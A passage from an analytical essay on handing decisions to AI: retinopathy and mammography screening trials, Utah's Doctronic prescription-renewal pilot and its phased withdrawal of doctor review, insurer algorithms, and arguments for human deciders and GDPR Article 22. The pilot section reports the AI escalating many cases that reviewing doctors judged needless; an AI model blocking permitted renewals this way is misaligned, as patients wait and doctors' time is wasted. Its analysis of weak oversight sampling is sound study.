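The errors are also fairly easy to recover from. A specialist examines everyone the device refers and can correct a false alarm. Nobody checks the negative results, but the disease usually develops slowly, so a missed case can still be caught if the patient returns a year later. The arrangement is much less safe for patients who don't return.

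Later trials suggest that the main benefit is access. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. All of the first group completed the examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second. Where most patients never have a more accurate examination, one that misses 13% of cases will find far more disease.

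Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has proposed a separate payment category for software-based services in 2027, which would include AI for diabetic eye disease. This may encourage wider use of these services.

### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

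In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could identify mammograms that needed only one reader. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. Software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

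*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancers detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and false alarms were only slightly more common, affecting 1.5% of women compared with 1.4%.

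Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some of them would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, are a more useful measure because they include the dangerous ones that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

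The difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did. It is therefore good evidence that a programme can cut its readings by nearly half without missing more cancers, but only weak evidence that AI prevents interval cancers.

In the trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman, but the software decided by itself how many radiologists would read each one. The trial can't show what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring images. It was also too short to show whether radiologists would lose skills, as one colonoscopy study suggested some doctors might.

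### How Utah plans to withdraw the doctors

People with chronic conditions often take the same drug for years and need their prescriptions renewed. Utah requires a licensed prescriber to do this, but has waived the rule for Doctronic, a start-up whose AI questions patients online. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months and may extend.

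The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks her record in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, to see whether a doctor has since changed the dose. The AI then asks her whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

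The agreement withdraws the doctors in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In phase one, the doctor reads cases before patients take the drug. In phase two, she reads just as many, but a patient may already have taken the drug by the time she finds a mistake.

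Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reports that doctors must review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before the AI can renew that class alone. The signed agreement is less strict, requiring review for 250 patients across all drugs. Its drug list has nine classes, so the press version would require about 2,250 reviews before full autonomy in every class. The list also has 192 entries, so 250 patients is little more than one per drug, and doctors could complete phase one without seeing any renewals of some of the riskier drugs.

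Checking 250 or even 1,250 patients is not enough to rule out rare harm. If doctors found no serious mistakes among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they found none among 1,250, it could still be as high as about 0.24%, or 24 serious mistakes in 10,000 renewals.

Monthly sampling wouldn't reliably find rare, serious errors. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 prescription renewals a month and ten are seriously wrong. Doctors who read a random 5% would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten. The sample could reveal a common fault, but the state would need reports from patients, pharmacists and hospitals to learn about a rare one.

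Doctors in Utah's AI pilot still had to approve every prescription renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The pilot has therefore tested the AI as decision support, but not yet on its own. Early headlines that Utah had removed doctors from renewals altogether were wrong.

### Which drugs the AI may renew

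The AI can't start a treatment or change a dose. The drug list also excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026).

The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, although the same memorandum proposes that patients taking them have current laboratory results on file before a renewal. It also included the diuretic chlorthalidone, for which the memorandum proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal, and metformin, a diabetes drug for which it names kidney tests as relevant.

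The office also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. For blood thinners, it wanted the AI to ask about bruising, other bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and to send the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state has dropped two drugs, although an undated State of Utah presentation mentions only one.

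### What the first five months showed

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the doctor thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that means:

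| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, because the doctor wanted more information |
| AI escalated (280) | 193 | 87, because the doctor thought the AI was overcautious |

If the AI had worked alone, the 65 renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. Most might have been harmless, since the doctor only wanted something more, such as a laboratory result. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at worst.

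The 87 needless escalations took up doctors' time and made some patients wait. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. This caution is sensible if a wrong renewal is usually worse than a delay, but it limits how much work the AI can save.

A 91% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often two doctors agree. The State of Utah presentation says reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which is reassuring about the AI's ordinary decisions. The state has also started an independent evaluation to check the company's data.

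### Why agreement with doctors isn't evidence about patients

The reviewing doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that she had fainted the week before, and the AI didn't ask, neither it nor the doctor would know. They would agree on the renewal, and the case would count as a success. The monitors in the Zurich experiment on maths scores had the same problem.

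The agreement rate would be 91% whether none or five of the 655 agreed renewals went to patients with a warning sign that nobody had noticed. It therefore can't be used to tell whether a system is safe or regularly misses the same thing as its reviewers.

A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may be too ready to accept it. When the doctor and the AI disagree, the AI may be right.

Doctronic's best-known figure has similar limits. In its proposal to the state, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. Its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%, so the two often recommended the same treatment despite different leading diagnoses. The company's founders were among the study's authors, and the cases weren't prescription renewals.

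To measure the effect on patients, researchers would compare hospital admissions, side effects and gaps in treatment between similar people who renewed prescriptions through the AI and those who renewed in the usual way. After three months, the state's office said it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most of those measures to later phases.

### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment to adjust doses, check for side effects and new interactions, and see whether the drug still works. Without one, the board argued, patients might stay on outdated treatment for years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

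The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that other medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that they could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to review the data with them.

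The reply is convincing about phase one but weaker about phase three, when most patients would have no doctor's review. But the board's argument compares the AI with careful individual reassessment, which many patients don't get now. According to the May memorandum, covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records.

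The memorandum also explains that this defence is incomplete because the AI can't make up for missing records by examining patients or talking to them face to face, and a patient's history matters most in chronic disease. In an example quoted in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but Doctronic's AI can't. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, points out that patients may mention a headache or a rash when they come in for a renewal, and a clinician then has to judge whether the drug is causing it.

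Utah considered requiring access to a patient's full medical record before renewal. It decided that the AI should only encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record the reason if they declined. A strict rule would have shut out many people who have no regular doctor, a group that includes about 22% of the state's adults by one estimate. These people may benefit most from easier renewals, but they are the least likely to have a doctor who would notice if something went wrong.

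### When a delay is more dangerous than a mistake

Making a patient wait for a doctor isn't always safe, because a patient who can't get an appointment for weeks may run out of a drug she needs. The May memorandum cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Easier renewals would prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

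Under the threshold rule, the decision to renew a drug depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Suppose interrupting a patient's blood thinner is a quarter as harmful as renewing it when she shouldn't be taking it. The doctor should withhold it only if the chance that she shouldn't be taking it is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. With a cholesterol drug, a short delay or a single wrong renewal usually does little harm, so the decision is easier to leave to a machine.

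Doctors can also supply enough medication for a few weeks while someone checks, rather than fully renewing or refusing a prescription. The memorandum recommends a similar approach for blood thinners, with a 30-day supply first and a doctor's visit by about day 90. If Utah let the AI issue only a short supply in doubtful cases, patients would avoid a gap in treatment and doctors would still have time to find most problems.

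### From renewals to new prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more medical pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's app can go further and write an initial prescription for an acne treatment, based on the patient's medical history and photographs of their face.

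Doctors will review Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them. They will review prescriptions for the next 400 patients after they are sent, and then at least 10% each month. Holland & Knight report that to move to the next phase, the app must match the reviewing doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that should have gone straight to a doctor. Doctronic's agreement lists its match rate with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic's rate of 91% would have fallen short of Nolla's 95% minimum, although the two apps do different tasks.

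A pass mark is an improvement, but 100 patients is a small sample. An app that scored exactly 95 out of 100 could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Nolla's main safeguard is that it can prescribe only eight treatments, all applied to the skin, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The state also consulted the medical board this time, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

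The federal government has not intervened so far, and the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to.

### Language models with real patients and on paper

The best evidence on language models in ordinary care comes from clinics in Nairobi. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who examined a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

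However, patients were not clearly better off. In the group with the tool, 3.8% later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the doctor does, so a study needs to be very large to detect a benefit. Staff at OpenAI, which made the underlying model, were among the researchers. The clinicians made every decision themselves, so the study supports using AI as a warning system rather than to treat patients on its own.

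Language models do better on written cases, where someone has already picked out the relevant facts, than when members of the public consult them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who talked to the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

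Some participants left out important details, and others didn't recognise the right answer when the model gave it. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the same problems could affect any service that relies on patients to describe their own condition, including Doctronic's.

### When an insurer's algorithm refuses care

Health insurers use algorithms to help decide which treatments to pay for. In the United States, patients have sued several insurers, claiming that software replaced the individual medical review they were entitled to.

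The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used it to cut off payment for elderly patients in nursing homes against their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says staff use the tool only as a guide and that it doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge allowed the claims for breach of contract to proceed and dismissed most of the others. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

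The lawsuit also alleges that the tool is wrong 90% of the time, because 90% of the refusals that were appealed were reversed. This doesn't follow, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals in 2023 and won 81.7% of those appeals, according to KFF, a health research organisation. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anything from about 10% to 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong. An insurer could narrow this range by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals.

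*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a Senate subcommittee report, found from UnitedHealthcare's own records that in 2022 the company refused 22.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay, up from 10.9% in 2020. Automation increased over the same period, but this doesn't show that an algorithm caused the rise in refusals.

Keeping a doctor's name on the decision may not help much. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was a simple way to speed up payment for routine tests. If the figures are right, the doctors formally made the decisions but can't have considered the patients' circumstances.

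An insurer can safely automate far more approvals than refusals. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses some money, whereas a wrong refusal may leave a sick person without treatment or with an appeal she is too ill to make. A Medicare pilot that began in six states in January 2026 follows this principle, since software can help review requests but a licensed clinician must make any refusal. However, the companies that run the pilot earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to hurry the clinician.

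## Are there reasons to keep a human that do not depend on accuracy?

People often object to a machine making decisions about them even when they accept that it is accurate. Some of their reasons are good, but most of these support a right of appeal, an explanation or an institution that answers for harm, rather than having a person decide every case. A human decision-maker matters most when nobody has settled what the decision should aim to achieve, or when someone asks for mercy.

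To separate these reasons from accuracy, suppose that the machine makes fewer mistakes than any person who could replace it.

### When nobody seems responsible

If a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible, there is a responsibility gap. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. The argument for a human decider that people draw from it has four steps:

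1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, so she must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted.
3. When such a machine causes harm, therefore, nobody may be responsible.
4. Somebody should be responsible for every important decision, so a person should make it.

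Matthias argued for the first three steps but not the fourth. He thought society could not realistically give up learning machines. He also thought adding a human checker would not solve the problem, because people want these machines where no expert is available. One of his examples was software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist.

With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions settle who is responsible. If a man burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias imagined an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since installation. The mistake also isn't a defect in the usual sense, because a lift that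 learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

The second step is weaker for many systems that make decisions about people. A lender can fit its risk score to past cases and then keep the formula fixed until the next version. Its developers can't foresee every result, but they can test the score on thousands of applications and estimate how often it is wrong. If they expect it to refuse 2% of good applicants and release it anyway, they have chosen to accept those refusals. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but treated this as a separate question. For a wrongly refused applicant, that question is probably more important, because the lender could have chosen another system or offered an appeal.

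*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues in a related reply that designers can take responsibility in advance for any harm their system causes, even if they wouldn't meet the usual conditions for blame afterwards. It also cites Johnson's view that a responsibility gap appears only if the people who develop and deploy machines choose to leave one.

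Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that too many people are responsible, not too few. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it. In Kiener's view, people owe this whenever they cause a type of harm that they had an obligation to guard against, even if they took every reasonable care. If the lorry drives itself, the engineers, testers, compliance staff and interface designers may all owe the parents the same.

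Kiener calls this an inference to the best explanation rather than a knockdown argument, and many philosophers would say the driver is not morally responsible at all. His account also leaves a practical problem, because if a dozen people are answerable, each can refer a grieving family to the others. Before switching the system on, an organisation could avoid this problem by naming the person who will answer for it.

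The debate is still open. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes "fatalists", who think the gap can't be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. The deflationists have the better case when a victim mainly needs compensation and a correction. Their case is weaker when a family wants someone punished for a death, but punishing a person who had no control would not give that family justice either.

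### When the nearest person takes the blame

An organisation can appear to close the responsibility gap by naming someone as responsible for each decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why this can make matters worse. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the people who built it.

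One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps supplying cooling water, and early news reports blamed human error. But a relief valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and that he might seek charges against the safety driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. She was partly to blame, because she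 had been looking down when her job was to watch the road, but Uber had given her a monitoring task that people are known to do badly over long periods.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries, by which time investigators had traced the fault. Her handful of well-known accidents can't show how common misplaced blame is, but they show that the human who is present isn't always the one responsible. A name on the form isn't enough to close the responsibility gap when an insurer's doctors spend 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

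### Being heard and given reasons

A benefits claimant might accept that the software is usually right and still want to tell someone what happened to her. Her argument has three premises:

1. When an institution makes a serious decision about a person, it owes her a chance to explain her case and an account of the reasons.
2. An explanation is worth little unless the decider can understand it.
3. Only a human being can understand it.

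If all three are true, the institution owes her a human decider. In support of the third, Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. They also warn that automation changes the decision by giving more weight to whatever can be counted. For example, a score might record a mother's missed appointments but not that she was caring for a dying parent.

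This warning applies better to scores than to language models, which can read the claimant's letter and take the dying parent into account. People disagree about whether these models understand what they read, but even if they do, she may want an answer from someone who could face the same misfortune.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines whether such arguments can justify a general legal right to have a human decide. European law already contains a version of this right. He begins with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq concludes that her case does not show that everyone needs a human decider, though it may seem to.

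He first points out that people already take part in every automated decision, because they choose the data, the target and the threshold. An engineer's work years earlier would therefore satisfy a right to "some" human involvement. To mean anything, it has to be a right to have a person look at the case after the machine has classified it.

Huq doubts that this later look shows more respect. A court can baffle a defendant as much as an algorithm can. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating when a powerful stranger hurries through her life story and ranks her, and she might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her. He also argues that automated decisions can have reasons, which the designers supply when they build the system. Those reasons can explain the general policy, but not why the system flagged Taylor.

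His main objection is that individual appeals can add more mistakes than they remove. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents who complain about low grades that their children deserved. Suppose an algorithm gives 1,000 students low grades, 100 of them wrong. If a fifth of the students in each group appeal, reviewers hear 20 justified appeals and 180 unjustified ones. If they accept 70% of the justified appeals and 15% of the unjustified ones, they correct 14 grades but make 27 correct grades wrong, so the number of wrong grades rises from 100 to 113.

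This total counts both mistakes equally. If an undeserved low grade does more than about twice as much harm as an undeserved high one, the appeals are still worthwhile. The ratio of harms could be larger for housing assistance, since losing a home is a disaster. Huq answers that wrongly accepting an appeal can also do serious harm, because giving a benefit to someone who doesn't qualify may deprive a needier person of it.

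Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common industry standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He leaves much of the detail to later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises the idea as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. The proposal's main advantage is that repairing a faulty background check helps everyone it would have wrongly flagged, including people who would never appeal.

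But even a well-calibrated system makes mistakes. If it decides 100,000 cases and gets 1% wrong, 1,000 people need a way to correct the result. Taylor would also struggle to prove the whole system was flawed, because the evidence would be in records she couldn't see. Appeals can supply some of that evidence. Huq accepts that they might help reveal systematic faults, as individual appeals did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The two rights therefore work better together than alone.

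A related complaint is that a machine judges someone by what similar people did. Huq illustrates this with a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. Only the friend's belief would change if the screen were another colour.

Guessing from similar cases is acceptable for many predictions, but it is a poor basis for punishing someone for a past act. Suppose an agency finds people guilty of fraud because 90% of claimants with similar records were guilty. A claimant can't protect herself by being honest, and the penalty gives her less reason to be. This is a strong argument for requiring evidence about the individual. But a machine can check a payslip and an official can rely on a stereotype, so Huq is right that it isn't an argument for requiring a human to decide.

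### Choosing the values

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there are tasks computers should not do even if they can. Writers often summarise his view as a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a calculation that someone could program, while choosing takes judgement about what matters. The argument for a human decider is then:

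1. Some decisions require a choice between values, such as a longer life and a more comfortable one.
2. A calculation can apply values that somebody has supplied, but it can't choose them.
3. These decisions therefore need a person.

People can instead choose the values once and let the machine apply them. A bank can set the cost of blocking an honest payment, and a committee can decide how much extra weight to give a child in a kidney exchange. This may be more democratic, because patients can see and challenge one published weight, whereas a hundred doctors might each apply a different one without saying so.

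The reply works well when cases are alike and values are stable, but less well when people discover what they value only by meeting a case. The Dutch childcare law may have looked strict as written, but it was much harder to defend when a mother had to repay her whole allowance because one small payment was unproven. Huq, though generally sceptical, accepts part of this point. He would not give machines decisions with an ethical component, and he notes that leaving a law's aims partly open can be useful so that judges can develop them.

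The reply that an agency chooses the values in advance is harder to apply to language models, because they can weigh considerations that nobody has reduced to numbers. An agency that asks one whether a family's hardship is "exceptional" relies on whatever values the model learned in training, and may not know what they are.

Some choices belong to the person whose life they affect, not to software or an official. Ji's *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term "opting" for a decision that may change a person's life and values and that she can't easily undo. An AI system can estimate whether a student will finish a course or find a job, but not what it will mean to her to become the person who lives that life. Ji warns that a ranked list of careers can look like a free choice while it narrows what she considers.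 The student herself needs to decide, and a careers adviser who picked for her would be no better than the software.

### Mercy against equal treatment

Mercy means treating someone less harshly than the rules permit, out of compassion. No rule-writer can foresee every case, and applying a rule to a person it doesn't fit can be cruel. Mercy also seems to require someone who understands suffering and could have refused to show it. If so, a person needs to be able to set the rule aside.

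A program could reduce a penalty whenever someone expressed remorse, but people would soon learn what to write to get the reduction, whether or not they were sorry.

The strongest objection to mercy is that it tends to be unequal. An official may feel compassion for someone who is articulate, or who reminds her of her own son, and none for an awkward man in the same position. Huq cites the US federal courts, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial disparities. The differences alone don't prove that sentences became worse, because judges may have responded to facts that the guidelines ignored. But a defendant whose sentence depends on which judge hears the case has reason to prefer the guidelines.

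Huq also argues that mercy can't support a right to a human decision, because by definition nobody is entitled to mercy. This is correct, but it leaves open whether a good institution would allow for mercy anyway. Many exceptions don't need mercy. If an agency is willing to excuse late claims from people in hospital, it can write that exception into the rule, and a machine can apply it to everyone.

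An official could be allowed to reduce a penalty, but not increase it, in cases that nobody foresaw, and would have to record why. The agency could then extend the same reduction to everyone in the same position, including people who never asked for it. Some inequality would remain until then, which is a reason to review the exceptions often.

### The same mistake everywhere

A mistake does more harm if the victim can't escape it by going elsewhere. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers, each with a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If all five use the same system and it gives them the same answer, the chance is 20%. Among 10,000 such applicants, about three would be rejected everywhere in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

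The average number of wrong rejections is one per applicant either way, so an ordinary measure of accuracy would show no difference. Halving the shared system's error rate to 10% would still leave 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants shut out.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call this kind of uniformity algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), they showed that it can also harm the employers. Under some conditions, each employer gains by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm whatever its rivals do, yet they all end up with worse hires than if none had switched.

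An invented example shows how. Two employers want the same outstanding applicant from a large pool, and a coin toss decides which of them picks first. Each has a recruiter who ranks her first 40% of the time, independently of the other recruiter. The shared software ranks her first 50% of the time and second 12% of the time. An employer's chance of hiring her is then:

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the software |
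|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its recruiter | 32% | 30% |
| Employer uses the software | 40% | 31% |

The software gives an employer a better chance whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each has a 31% chance, compared with 32% if both keep their recruiters. When the software misses the applicant for one employer, it usually misses her for the other too, whereas a second recruiter might have noticed her.

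The remedy in this example is to have different deciders, whether or not they are human. Somebody hires the applicant 64% of the time with two recruiters and 70% of the time with one recruiter and the software. With two independent programs, each as good as the shared one, the figure would be 75%.

Human mistakes are often not independent either. Recruiters may share a prejudice, look for the same degrees, or call the same former boss. Suppose 10% of qualified applicants have a foreign-sounding name, and each recruiter has a 92% chance of wrongly rejecting them and a 12% chance of wrongly rejecting anyone else. The average is still 20%, but the chance that all five employers reject an applicant rises from 0.032% to about 6.6%, and nearly everyone they shut out has a foreign-sounding name. On these figures, a shared system would be worse overall, but it might be better for that group, whose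 chance of being shut out could fall from 66% to 20%.

### The moral case for automation

If the machine makes fewer mistakes, keeping a person does avoidable harm, and the institution owes a good reason to the people it exposes to that harm. If a hospital keeps a doctor who misses more cancers than the software would, patients' liking for a human touch isn't a good enough reason unless the patients who bear the risk have agreed to it.

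Inconsistency is unjust in itself, because two people with the same case deserve the same answer. Prejudice is worse, and it is often easier to find in a machine than in an official. An auditor with access to a model like the Dutch tax administration's can change the nationality in a file, run it again and compare the scores. The same test wouldn't work on an official, who would remember the family's case from the first time.

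Delay also harms people, such as when a patient runs out of a drug while waiting for a doctor's approval. Rejecting a machine that works can also cause harm. According to Huq, Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes but dropped it in 2018 under community pressure. The people who then chose where to dig found defective pipes far less often. Residents may have had good reasons to distrust the city, but the change left some of them waiting longer for safe water.

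Some legal scholars argue that the law should sometimes require automation when lives are at stake. An example shows the strength and limits of this view. Suppose a task causes 100 deaths a year when people do it. A regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that a machine would cause 60 deaths a year and a 20% chance that it would cause 200. A perfect one-year trial would show which figure is correct without putting anyone at risk.

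If the regulator waits until the trial ends to allow the machine, it expects to save 32 lives in each of the following nine years, or 288 over ten years. If it allows the machine immediately and can still learn the truth within a year, it expects to save another 12 in the first year, for a total of 300. But if early use would hide the failures or be impossible to reverse, it expects to save only 12 a year, or 120 in total. Waiting for evidence is therefore sometimes safer, but a regulator that collects no evidence while it waits accepts deaths that the machine could be expected to prevent.

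The totals also don't show who dies. Some of the 60 people the machine kills might have survived under human control, and the lower total won't comfort their families much. This doesn't outweigh saving 40 lives a year, but it does strengthen the families' claim to an explanation and compensation.

### Which arguments need a human decider?

Most of the arguments for a human call for something narrower than a person who decides every case:

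| Concern | What would meet it | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named person or organisation that answers for the system and compensates victims | No |
| Misplaced blame | Blame that matches each person's actual control | No |
| Being heard | Reasons, and an appeal to someone who can consider new facts and change the result | On appeal |
| Judgement by statistics | Evidence about what the individual did | No |
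| Choice of values | A public decision about the aims | Only where nobody can settle the aims in advance |
| Choices about one's own life | Honest information about the options | Yes, the person whose life it is |
| Mercy | An official with the power to set a rule aside | Yes, in exceptional cases |
| The same mistake everywhere | Different systems, or another route to the same job or service | No |

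An institution can meet the concerns that do need an official without losing much accuracy. Suppose a machine is wrong in 5% of 100,000 cases and officials would be wrong in 15%. Having officials decide every case would add 10,000 mistakes. Having them decide only the 2% of cases that raised an unsettled question of values or a plea for mercy would add about 200, and people would disagree about whether many of those were mistakes.

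## When does the law require a human to decide?

Few laws require a person to make a decision from start to finish. More often, laws stop an organisation from leaving the decision entirely to software, but differ in how much the person has to do. The EU restricts decisions that software makes alone, and will soon require certain AI systems to have controls for a human overseer. In September 2026, California passed a law that requires employers to corroborate a dismissal based mainly on software, and another that reserves clinical work for licensed professionals.

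### Europe's limit on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. It covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and that have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human involvement. An organisation may make such a decision only if:

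- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or
- the person has given explicit consent.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She may therefore reach a human only after an automated refusal. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

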